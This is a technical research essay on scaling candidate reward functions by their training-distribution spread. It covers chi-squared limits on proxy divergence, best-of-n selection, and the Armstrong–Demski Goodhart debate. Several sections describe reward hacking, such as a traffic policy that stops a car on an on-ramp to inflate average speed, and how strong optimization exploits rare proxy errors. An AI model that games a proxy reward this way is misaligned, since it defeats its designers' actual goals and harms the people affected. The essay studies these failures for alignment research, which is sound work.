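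C is easier to test because it disagrees with A on the training data. If judges consistently prefer higher task quality, their judgments are evidence against C, which ignores task quality, and enough of them will push C's weight well below 0.001. But these judgments provide little evidence about whether the side effect also matters, so x + 5y and x − 5y fit the data about equally well. If both are candidates with equal weights, each has a large influence in deployment, but their side-effect terms cancel and the mixture is x. If the designer includes only one of them, its side-effect term remains, and how the system treats the side effect depends almost entirely on the prior and the choice of candidates.

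Statistical guarantees for reward learning are weaker in directions along which the training data varied little. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the error in a linear reward fitted to comparisons, but the bound weights each direction in feature space by how much the compared options varied along it. With the spreads in the example, the bound allows an error in y's coefficient a hundred times larger than in x's. The paper also constructs cases in which a system that simply maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it learns from. For demonstrations, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but its error measure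 also discounts directions the data can't identify.

Real reward models behave similarly. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Validation accuracy gives a designer almost no reason to weight one of these models above another, although the choice affects what the system produces.

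### Candidates that barely vary in training

Near-constant candidates have the smallest divisors. Under the usual convention, a candidate that is exactly constant on the sample has no influence, but one that varies by a millionth is stretched to a spread of 1 like any other. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the same jump in a related procedure, which normalizes the rewards of several answers to one prompt. The average squared normalized reward is 1 if the original spread is above zero and 0 if it equals zero. Neural networks seldom output exactly the same number for different inputs, so the outputs of a network that has learned nothing about the training situations will usually be stretched to a spread of 1 as well.

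Adding a small constant ε to the divisor gives it a smooth minimum. A candidate's influence on P becomes wσ/(σ + ε), which is close to w when σ is much larger than ε and falls to zero as σ does. But ε is hard to choose. The value of 0.0001 that Olaleye and colleagues use would barely affect C, raising its divisor from 0.01 to 0.0101 and lowering its influence from 1 to 0.99. An ε of 0.1 would reduce C's influence to 0.09 and, with C left out and B's weight back at 0.1, cut B's share from 85% to about 36%. The effect of ε also depends on the candidate's unit. If C were multiplied by 1,000, an ε of 0.1 would barely affect it, even though C would express the same preferences. A minimum divisor brings back the dependence on arbitrary units that normalization was meant to remove, and it works as intended only when the candidates share a unit.

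The divisor is also an estimate from a finite sample. This hardly matters for values with a bell-shaped distribution, since 1,000 situations determine the standard deviation to within about 2%. It matters much more for rare events. Suppose y is 1 in one training situation out of 10,000 and 0 in all the others, which gives it a spread of 0.01, as before. A sample of 5,000 situations has a 61% chance of containing no such case. C's estimated spread is then zero, its divisor is ε alone, and with ε at 0.0001 its magnification in deployment is 100,000. If the sample contains one case, the estimated spread is 0.014 and the magnification is about 700. With a weight of 0.001, one sampled situation therefore changes C's influence from 100 to 0.7. Paruolo and colleagues also warn that standardization may not work well for very skewed or long-tailed variables.

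Normalization can also amplify noise in the candidates themselves. If a candidate varies little in training and most of that variation is fitting error, normalization scales the error up to a spread of about 1. Researchers have studied this problem in language-model training that normalizes rewards within the answers to each prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum noise in the resulting update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Part I* (2025) reports that dividing rewards by their spread amplified them excessively when the spread became very small, but that training was stable with or without the division when the spread stayed high.

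*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true value plus noise. Dividing by the spread of the rewards helps when the differences between them are mostly real and hurts when they are small and noisy. With a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. These results concern noise during training, where the divisor changes with every prompt, but a divisor computed on P and then frozen would apply the same error in every deployment situation.

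### A neglected warning or an artefact

Even a thousandfold magnification can be appropriate, because a candidate can be flat in training when the thing it measures was absent there. Suppose a robot learned to clean in rooms without any chemicals. A candidate that penalizes spilling them would have assigned nearly the same value to every training situation, and its small spread would show only that the danger never came up. Once the robot works in a laboratory, people would want it to follow that candidate. On this reading, dividing by the small spread restores a concern that the training situations gave no chance to appear.

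Some statistical evidence supports paying attention to combinations of features that vary little in the training data. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, compared the most-varying and least-varying combinations of two correlated, normally distributed variables. The least-varying combination was more sensitive when one variable's mean changed, when one variable's variance rose, or when the correlation weakened. Some changes had the opposite effect. For example, a fall in one variable's variance usually showed up more in the most-varying combination. Simulations with 20 and 100 variables gave the same pattern on average, though results varied widely from case to case. A new danger that affects only a few features is therefore likely to show up in combinations that varied little before. However, Tveten measured how detectable a change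 is, and a detectable change may be harmless.

On the opposite reading, the candidate varied little because its variation was noise or because little is at stake under it. This is the low-stakes objection to giving every theory equal influence. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raised a version of it against normalizing by the range from worst to best, which can give overwhelming weight to theories under which bad outcomes happen not to matter.

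The influence formula gives the same number on either reading. That number also doesn't depend on whether a candidate rewards or penalizes the side effect. C rewards it, so magnifying C makes the system seek the side effect out. A candidate equal to −y would be magnified by exactly the same amount, but would make the system avoid the side effect. With a weight of 0.001 on −y and 0.9 on A, and leaving B aside, the system would give up about 1.1 standard deviations of task quality to avoid a side effect of size 10. That trade is well worth making if y measures spilled chemicals, but not if y measures how many lines the robot writes to its log file. We can't tell from data collected in rooms where y hardly varied whether the designers would have wanted the trade.

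## How far agreeing candidates can move apart

In the running example, the side effect y varied a thousand times more in deployment than in training, and nothing limited how far candidates A and B could move apart. A designer who limits the distance between the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q also limits that separation. A short calculation shows this and provides an argument for measuring spread on P.

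### Measuring the shift

The density ratio of a situation, L(s) = Q(s)/P(s), is how many times as likely the situation is under Q as under P. Suppose 99% of training situations are ordinary and 1% are unusual, and the system's choices change these shares to 90% and 10%. The density ratio is then about 0.91 for the ordinary situations and 10 for the unusual ones.

The chi-squared divergence combines the density ratios into one number:

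χ² = Σ P(s)[L(s) − 1]².

The average of L over P is always 1, so χ² is the variance of the density ratio under P. It is zero if Q and P are the same. In the example, χ² is 0.99 × 0.09² + 0.01 × 9², or about 0.82, nearly all from the unusual situations. If those situations had made up only 0.1% of training, the same 10% share in deployment would give a χ² of 9.8.

### What a limited shift allows

Let Z be a candidate's normalized reward, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on P. Call its mean on Q the candidate's gain. Since Q(s) = P(s)L(s) and the mean of Z on P is zero,

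gain = Σ P(s)L(s)Z(s) = Σ P(s)[L(s) − 1]Z(s).

The average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Here the average squares are χ² for L − 1 and 1 for Z, so a normalized candidate can gain or lose at most √χ². In the example of ordinary and unusual situations, this limit is about 0.9 standard deviations.

For small shifts, candidates can come very close to this limit. Let δ = √χ² and Q(s) = P(s)[1 + δZ(s)], so that the relative change in each situation's probability is proportional to the candidate's score. Q has a divergence of exactly δ² and gives the candidate a gain of exactly δ. It is a valid distribution as long as no situation scores more than 1/δ standard deviations below the mean, which would make its probability negative. For δ = 0.1, the cutoff is 10 standard deviations below the mean, and a candidate with bell-shaped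 scores almost never scores that low.

The case for normalizing on the training distribution P is that it gives every candidate the same maximum gain from a small departure from P. This holds if the system must stay within a small chi-squared budget but can otherwise produce any distribution. A candidate with weight w can then add at most wδ to the mixture. Without normalization, its limit would be wδ times its standard deviation on P, so the choice of unit would matter. The argument relies only on the fact that this standard deviation determines how much a candidate can gain, not on whether one can be unfair to a theory.

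When the system maximizes the mixture within the budget, each candidate gains δ times its correlation with the mixture on P. If the candidates are uncorrelated, their gains are proportional to their weights. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gains are about 0.99δ and 0.11δ.

A budget also keeps y from dominating the mixture x + 0.5y, which in the earlier example favoured the novel option once y passed about 4, or 400 training standard deviations. A policy with an average y of 4 has a divergence of at least 400², or 160,000. With a budget of 100, the average of y can't exceed 0.1, so the side effect adds at most 0.05 to the mixture.

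The same reasoning limits the disagreement between two candidates. If Z₁ and Z₂ have correlation ρ on P, their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 1 − 2ρ. Applying the inequality to the difference gives

|gain of Z₁ − gain of Z₂| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)χ²).

For A and B, ρ is 0.99875. With a divergence of 0.01, their gains can differ by at most 0.005 standard deviations. The divergence would have to reach about 400 before their gains could differ by one standard deviation.

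### Where the limits end

These limits apply to averages, so they do little to limit disagreement in rare situations. A shift that makes a one-in-a-million situation a hundred times more common, or one in 10,000, has a divergence of only 0.01. If the candidates differ greatly in that situation, the difference barely affects the averages, but it could still matter a great deal to whoever is present when the situation occurs.

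If a situation has zero probability under P but nonzero probability under Q, the divergence is infinite and there is no limit on how far apart the candidates can move. A finite training sample also can't show whether a situation that never appeared was impossible or only rare.

The divergence can be infinite even when P gives some probability to everything. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) gives a formula for normal distributions. If P and Q have the same mean and Q has v times the variance of P, then

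χ² = 1/√(v(2 − v)) − 1

for v below 2. The divergence is 0.15 when v is 1.5, 1.3 when v is 1.9 and 6.1 when v is 1.99. From v = 2 onwards it is infinite, because the density ratio grows so quickly in the tails that its variance has no finite value. In the running example y has a million times its training variance in deployment, so if the features are normally distributed, the limit disappears long before Q gets that wide.

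When the divergence is infinite, the inequality no longer limits how far apart the candidates' averages can move, but the averages can still be equal. If x and y keep a mean of zero in deployment, A and B have the same average there too, although they disagree about many individual situations.

Shifting the mean also increases the divergence quickly. Moving a normal distribution by m standard deviations without changing its variance gives a divergence of e^(m²) − 1, which is 1.7 for one standard deviation, 54 for two and about 8,100 for three. Changes across independent features compound. Making the variance 1.5 times as large in one feature gives a divergence of 0.15, but the same change in 100 independent features gives about 1.8 million. A limit on the divergence that seems loose for a single feature can be very strict for a system with many.

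### Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-n sampling is a common way to optimize a language model's answers. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Here the model is the reference policy, P is the distribution of the answers it writes, and Q is the distribution of the returned answers.

We can find the density ratio by ranking answers from 0 to 1 by the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. The best of n has rank u with density nu^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single answer. Squaring this density, integrating from 0 to 1 and subtracting 1 gives

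χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives this expression as an upper bound. The calculation above is exact if the scores have no ties. Ties make the divergence smaller, since picking the best of several answers changes the output little when a model nearly always writes the same one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) similarly shows that the usual best-of-n formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under Q, can exceed the true value by an arbitrarily large amount.

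Suppose the system selects answers using one candidate, whose scores are normally distributed, and a second candidate has a correlation of 0.99 with it on P. All gains below are in training standard deviations.

| Samples, n | χ² | Expected gain of the selecting candidate | Largest permitted disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
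| 10,000 | 4,999 | 3.9 | 10.0 |

With n = 1,000 samples, the permitted disagreement is as large as the gain. The divergence grows roughly in proportion to n, while the gain grows very slowly, so more samples make the guarantee weaker. To keep the permitted disagreement below a tenth of the gain at n = 1,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.9999.

Real candidates may disagree much less than this. If the two are jointly normal, the second candidate's gain is 0.99 times the first's, and they disagree by only 0.03 at n = 1,000. But their correlation on P is also 0.99 if the second matches the first everywhere except in the top thousandth of answers, where it is about 4.5 standard deviations lower. The best of 1,000 samples comes from that top thousandth 63% of the time, so the second candidate gains only about 0.4 while the first gains 3.2.

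Scoring 1,000 training answers with both candidates may not reveal that they differ. There is a 37% chance that none of those answers comes from the top thousandth, and the candidates then look perfectly correlated.

Mroueh shows that if a normalized reward has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance, its gain is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 at n = 1,000, which limits the gain to about 3.4, compared with 22 under the chi-squared limit. Applying Mroueh's inequality to the difference between two candidates with a correlation of 0.99 tightens the limit on their disagreement from 3.2 to about 0.5. This limit does not apply to the example with the top thousandth, where the difference is zero almost everywhere and very large once in a thousand times. Such heavy tails matter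 under strong optimization.

### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the same inequality to define and limit reward hacking. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

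One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained only to maximize average speed stops a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic moves freely while everyone behind the stopped car waits indefinitely.

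The definition admits many realistic proxies that would fail a requirement to be close to the true reward everywhere. It also excludes the negative of the true reward, since its correlation with the true reward is −1.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

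The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the normalized proxy minus r times the normalized true reward. Under the base policy, this difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The divergence compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The theorem requires that the new policy visit only state–action pairs that the base policy also visits.

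Despite the factor 1/r, a worse proxy does not give a better guarantee, because a weaker correlation also enlarges the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², which is about 0.87√χ² for r = 0.99 and 0.27√χ² for r = 0.5.

A normalized mixture of the candidates can serve as the proxy. If one of the candidates is the true reward, r is that candidate's correlation with the mixture on P. In the running example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A's correlation with the mixture is about 0.99999. If A is the true reward, the penalty is only about 0.005√χ², so the guarantee holds under fairly large shifts. If the true reward is a candidate that hardly correlates with the mixture, the guarantee provides almost no protection.

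The theorem suggests training the policy on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs less regularization. Laidlaw and colleagues call their method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It trains a discriminator network to distinguish the new policy's state–action pairs from the base policy's, and uses the discriminator's output to estimate the density ratio.

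They tested it in five environments: the traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation in which the policy sets lockdown levels, a glucose simulation in which the policy sets insulin doses for diabetes, a language model trained on a small reward model with a larger one as the true reward, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

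| Environment | Base policy | No regularization | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same method | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

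In every case, policies trained without regularization did worse than the base policy, and policies regularized over states and actions did better. In traffic and glucose, the regularized policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation they achieved about 11%, presumably because the best lockdown policies lie far from those in the base policy's training data.

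Penalizing only changes in action probabilities failed to improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. A policy can look almost the same as the base policy at every step, giving only slightly less insulin, and still leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities, there are cases in which the penalized objective rises while the true reward falls. For a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

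They also compared chi-squared with the KL penalty that is standard for language models. Both are averages over the new policy's behaviour, but an answer with a density ratio of 1,000 contributes 999 to the chi-squared divergence and only 6.9 to the KL divergence. A few very unusual answers therefore add little to the KL penalty. In the language-model experiment, another model judged the trained policy's answers against the base policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL, but the worst of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%.

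These results use the best regularization strength for each method, chosen by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. In traffic, the best strength for the state–action penalty gave a true reward of −1.15 thousand, while a quarter of that strength gave −54 thousand, almost as bad as no regularization. The strength the theorem recommends depends on r, which is usually unknown.

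The theorem also does not guarantee that the system can improve. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy raises both rewards without visiting anything new, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In such cases the method can still keep the system from doing worse than the base policy.

### Low error on the training data

Reward models are usually reported with their error on held-out data, not their correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. An error of 1% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.99. Even at a correlation of 0.99, nearly the whole gain from 1,000 samples can disappear, as in the best-of-n example.

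Regret is how much true reward the system loses compared with the best policy available. Suppose P gives every situation a probability of at least p, and the learned reward has an average absolute error of ε on P. No density ratio can exceed 1/p, so the average error under any policy is at most ε/p. The system can overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one, each by at most ε/p, so its regret is at most 2ε/p. With p = 0.0005 and ε = 0.00001, the regret is at most 0.04.

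For any fixed training distribution P that covers every situation, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but no single threshold above zero works for every P. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learned reward is correct everywhere except in one situation with a probability of 1 in 10,000, where the true reward is 0 and the learned reward is 2. The average error is only 0.0002. A system optimizing the learned reward will bring this situation about if it can, and if it could have earned a true reward of 1 elsewhere, its regret is 1, the largest possible.

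A weak penalty for leaving P doesn't change this. A policy that moves entirely to that one situation has a KL divergence from P of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, its learned reward minus the penalty is still 1.08, which is higher than any policy that avoids the situation can score. The coefficient needed to prevent this move depends on how rare and how large the mistake is, and we can't determine either from a low average error.

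### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has a fixed correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and spread under the reference policy. They then optimize the policy for its reward under whichever of these functions is worst for it.

Since changing the fixed mean and spread doesn't change which policy is best, we can set them to 0 and 1. Every reward in the set then has the form

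rZ + √(1 − r²)W,

where Z is the normalized proxy and W is any function with mean 0 and spread 1 that is uncorrelated with Z under the reference policy. The first part is fixed, and an adversary may choose W. The worst W is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did, after removing whatever the proxy explains. If g is the policy's gain on the proxy, its gain under the worst reward is

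rg − √(1 − r²)√(χ² − g²),

and this is what Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximize. The quantity under the second root can't be negative, because g is at most √χ².

The formula resembles the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it gives the exact worst case, since some reward in the set reaches it. No stronger guarantee is therefore possible using only the mean, spread and correlation. For best-of-n with a normally distributed proxy and r = 0.99, the worst reward in the set gains 1.3 standard deviations with 10 samples, 1.6 with 100 and 0.1 with 1,000. With 10,000 samples it falls by 6.1 while the proxy rises by 3.9, so two rewards that agree almost perfectly on P can move far in opposite directions.

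Liu and colleagues compared their max–min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The worst-case columns give gains over the reference policy in standard deviations, and the other columns give true reward, in thousands for glucose.

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max–min | True, reference | True, ORPO | True, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
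| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

The max–min policies had far better worst cases, but they earned less true reward than ORPO in three of the five environments. Every worst-case figure is still negative, so each trained policy would score below the reference policy under some reward with the assumed correlation. The max–min policies improved on the reference under the actual true reward every time, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee that improvement.

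The ORPO figure for the pandemic simulation implies an estimated divergence in the tens of trillions. Even with regularization, that policy was far outside the region where the inequality is informative.

Making the set of rewards smaller can give a more useful guarantee. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, with no negative weights. When the evaluation used the proxy's own features, these policies had worst-case gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. The stronger guarantee depended on having listed the right features, since the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation used the features of the true reward, including ones absent from the proxy.

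The method's performance also depends on the assumed correlation, r. In the tomato world, max–min training scored 8.24 with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.37 with r = 0.9. The reference policy scores 5.96. Liu and colleagues chose r by comparing worst-case returns, and say they have no principled way to choose it. If some true rewards are available, they suggest estimating r from a sample and using the lower end of its confidence interval. That helps with ordinary sampling error, but the estimate will still be too high if the sample has no cases from the rare region where two rewards disagree.

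Liu and colleagues' worst-case figures leave out state–action pairs that the reference policy never visited, where the worst case has no limit. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on such pairs. They attribute this partly to a poorly trained discriminator, and training it longer roughly halved the share. The max–min policy had no detected visits to such pairs in traffic, but spent about 0.001% of its time on them in the tomato world. If the worst reward there were a million standard deviations below average, those visits alone would lower the policy's average reward by about 10 standard deviations.

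In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator detected no unvisited pairs for any policy, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have failed to recognize them.

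## What strong optimization does to a normalized mixture

Unless someone limits how far the deployment distribution Q can diverge from the training distribution, the system's choices determine Q, and it selects the situations where the mixture is highest.

On the training distribution P, the mixture has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1, because it is a weighted average of functions that each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, it can reach 20 in at most 1 in 401 training situations. Because it is a weighted average, it can reach 20 only where at least one candidate scores 20 or more. So a system that pushes the mixture that high ends up in situations that are rare or absent in training and where at least one candidate's score is extreme.

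The extreme candidate doesn't have to be likely. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the normalized mixture of A and B is about x + 0.5y. Suppose the system can raise task quality x to at most 4, because a task can only be done so well, but can raise the side effect y to 100. The maximum task quality then adds 4 points to the mixture, while the maximum side effect adds 50.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes the same pattern. A system with many candidates will put its effort into the few that are easy to optimize and not too improbable. Armstrong says that normalizing the candidates removes this problem "entirely", though it introduces small distortions. This is true if every candidate runs from 0 for the worst outcome the system could bring about to 1 for the best, because then none can offer more than the others. The claim fails when the scale comes from training data,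 because Armstrong is worried about very high values in unforeseen situations, and the training data don't include those situations.

### A mixture of proxies is another proxy

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* responds to Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), which argues that a system no longer has a Goodhart problem if it properly accounts for all its uncertainty about human values. Demski had once accepted this claim for the regressional version of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew that view in his response.

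The argument assumes that a somewhat wrong reward function is unsafe to optimize hard. A weighted average of such functions is also somewhat wrong. It may be closer to the truth than the functions it combines and so withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree and expects it to break down about as badly in the end.

The usual defence is that maximizing expected value is the best anyone can do under uncertainty. Demski agrees, if the true utility function is drawn from the system's probability distribution or if that distribution captures exactly what the designer believes. A distribution that fits inside a computer probably meets neither condition, because the world that contains the computer is far more complicated. Normalization adds the condition that the candidate rewards be measured in a common unit. If normalizing on the training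 data gives B fifty times its proper scale, even a system with perfect probabilities will maximize the wrong sum.

Armstrong replies that the candidates should include the true values. In Armstrong's research, a constructive process defines the desired utility function, so the set contains it by definition, provided the set is large enough that nothing is missing. Demski leans towards methods that don't assume the true values are in the set, partly because people may "not exactly" have a utility function.

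The true function must be in the set, and *When Goodharting is optimal* adds that it must not start with an unfairly low probability. It usually will, because learning methods tend to favour simple functions, which tend to leave out something crucial. If a prior halves the probability for every extra bit of description, a true function that takes 20 more bits than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. Armstrong calls this probably the most important issue in the area, and in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) grants that the Goodhart problem always remains if key variables are missing.

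Normalizing on training data works poorly with a very large set of candidates. Each added feature can raise the largest possible magnification, and a larger set includes more candidates that barely varied in training. Candidate C, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, already had more influence in deployment than A. A designer who follows Armstrong's advice on coverage and then normalizes on P should expect many candidates like C.

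A commenter on Demski's post proposed weakening the requirement so that the true values can be missing from the candidates, as long as some candidate rules out everything the true values would rule out. That would be enough in a system where one candidate can block a plan. But in a weighted average, a candidate can only give the plan a negative score, which large enough positive scores from other candidates will outweigh.

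### A weight is an exchange rate

Demski's second point is that a candidate's weight only sets the rate at which the system trades that candidate's reward for another's. If the trade is good enough, the system will give up all of that candidate's reward, so a weight of 30% does not guarantee that 30% of the outcome will suit it. Demski estimates that the true function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any consideration.

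The threshold of one half depends on the candidates having equal ranges. If each runs from 0 to 1, moving a candidate with weight w from its best outcome to its worst lowers the mixture's value by w, and the other candidates can raise it by at most 1 − w, so the move can't increase the total when w is above one half. Scaling on training data doesn't equalize the ranges, so no weight below 1 guarantees that a candidate won't be pushed to its worst outcome. In the earlier choice between a familiar option and a novel one, the mixture favored the option A ranked lower, even though A had a weight of 0.9.

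In the comments, Demski gives the example of a system that puts 50% on a utility function counting paperclips and 50% on one counting staples. It has no reason to turn half the universe into each. It might look for an object that serves as both, but if that object takes noticeably more material than a plain paperclip or staple, the system makes only whichever plain one is more efficient.

Armstrong describes a robot in a similar position. One candidate rewards it for each turn on a left-hand square and the other for each turn on a right-hand square, with probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. The best policy under the mixture is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong argues that this is less unfair than it looks. Before it is known which candidate will be more probable, picking one square and staying there has a higher expected reward under both candidates than walking back and forth, which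 wastes turns.

That argument works only if the two rewards are on almost exactly the same scale. Multiplying the right-hand reward by 1.01 raises its effective weight to 50.4, so the robot goes right and stays there forever. Sampling error in one divisor, which is about 2% with 1,000 training situations, could therefore determine which side the robot stays on.

Armstrong's answer to this problem is diminishing returns. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart effects largely because their values have diminishing returns. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Armstrong also objects that Demski's threshold of one half applies only if the true utility function is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable sharply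 reduces utility, the best outcome under the mixture will usually preserve that variable.

Suppose a system divides 100 units of a resource, giving a units to what one candidate values and b to what the other values, with rewards ln a and ln b and weights that sum to 1. The sum w₁ ln a + w₂ ln b is largest when a is 100w₁ and b is 100w₂, so under logarithmic returns each candidate's share equals its weight. Errors in scale also have smaller effects. With weights of 50.1% and 49.9%, a 1% error in one reward's scale moves about a quarter of a unit.

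The reply has two requirements, and using a scale from training data may mean that neither is met. Only large errors in the scale do harm here. For example, if b hardly varied in training, the second candidate's normalized reward might be 50 ln b. Even with a weight of 0.1, that candidate would then receive about 85 of the 100 units.

The other requirement is that the wrong candidates also have diminishing returns. Suppose a system divides 100 units between a and b, where the true reward is ln a with a weight of 0.9 and a false candidate is b with a weight of 0.1. The system adds units to a until another would raise the weighted sum by less than 0.1, which happens at a = 9, and puts the other 91 into b. With 10,000 units to divide, a is still 9.

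A commenter on Armstrong's post raised this problem, noting that functions with slowly diminishing returns would probably dominate an average and that the right rate could be hard to infer. Armstrong answered that one should renormalize those functions. Again, this works if the normalization covers the amounts the system could reach. If a varied only between 9 and 11 in training, ln a and a straight line correlate at about 0.9997 over that range, and normalization gives them nearly the same values there. At a = 10,000, the normalized line is far higher than the normalized logarithm.

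How much this matters depends on which compromises are available. Armstrong describes them using the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where no candidate's reward can increase without another's decreasing. When the boundary bulges outward, intermediate outcomes score fairly well under every candidate, and a small error in the weights moves the system only a little way along the boundary. When the boundary is flat, as it is for the robot, a small error can move the system from one end to the other.

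### Familiar and unfamiliar plans

Demski's third point is that the best-scoring plan will probably be unlike those people have judged, unless a familiar plan already earns the maximum score. Candidates with substantial weight all fit the same feedback, so they agree more about familiar plans than about unfamiliar ones. Some familiar plans will score fairly well with every candidate, but the system searches for the highest score, and there are many more unfamiliar plans, with more widely scattered scores.

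As an invented example, suppose the mixture's scores are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 among 1,000 familiar plans and 5 among a million unfamiliar ones. The best familiar plan would score about 3.2 and the best unfamiliar one about 24, so a strong optimizer would choose the unfamiliar plan. The candidate reward functions that score this plan very low may all still be in the mixture, but they are "out-voted", as Demski puts it.

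Reward models for language models diverge in this way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization models with reinforcement learning and, every 2,000 steps, checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked five summaries of the same post. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak.

Demski replies that candidates that fit the same data should overlap a good deal, which makes it hard to satisfy most of them while entirely failing one. But this helps only if the overlap extends to the plans that the system finds. When candidates overlap on P, the chi-squared bounds limit their disagreement under small shifts but give no useful guarantee for large ones. A and B correlate at 0.999 in training, yet B still took over. Demski finds the idea promising but not quite helpful enough.

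Another reply, from a commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, is that the system should start with a broad set of candidates and narrow it by asking its overseer questions. An answer is most useful when some candidates score an unfamiliar plan very high and others score it very low, so the system would mostly stick to familiar plans and check before trying anything else. Rohin Shah made a related objection to Armstrong's post, arguing that a system able to learn more about the true reward should almost never treat the current average as its goal, and Armstrong agreed.

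Demski replies that gathering information takes resources, so the system will gather only so much. Eventually no evidence worth gathering can distinguish the remaining candidates, and the system then optimizes their average as hard as it can.

A scale from training data makes this worse, because it affects how much the system will give up to ask a question. A scores the familiar option (x = 2, y = 0) 2 training standard deviations higher than the novel one (x = 0, y = 10), while B scores the novel one 48 higher, so without asking, the system picks the novel one. There is a 90% chance that A is correct and this choice loses 2, so a question that settled which reward function is correct would be worth 1.8.

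Now suppose that waiting for the answer forfeits 5% of B's advantage from the novel option if B is right. The expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × 0.05 × 48, or 0.24. The question is worth 1.8, so the system asks. A larger side effect makes the system less likely to ask. If y is 100, B's advantage grows to about 500 and the expected loss from waiting grows to 2.5. The question is still worth 1.8, because A loses the same 2 as before, so the system goes ahead without asking.

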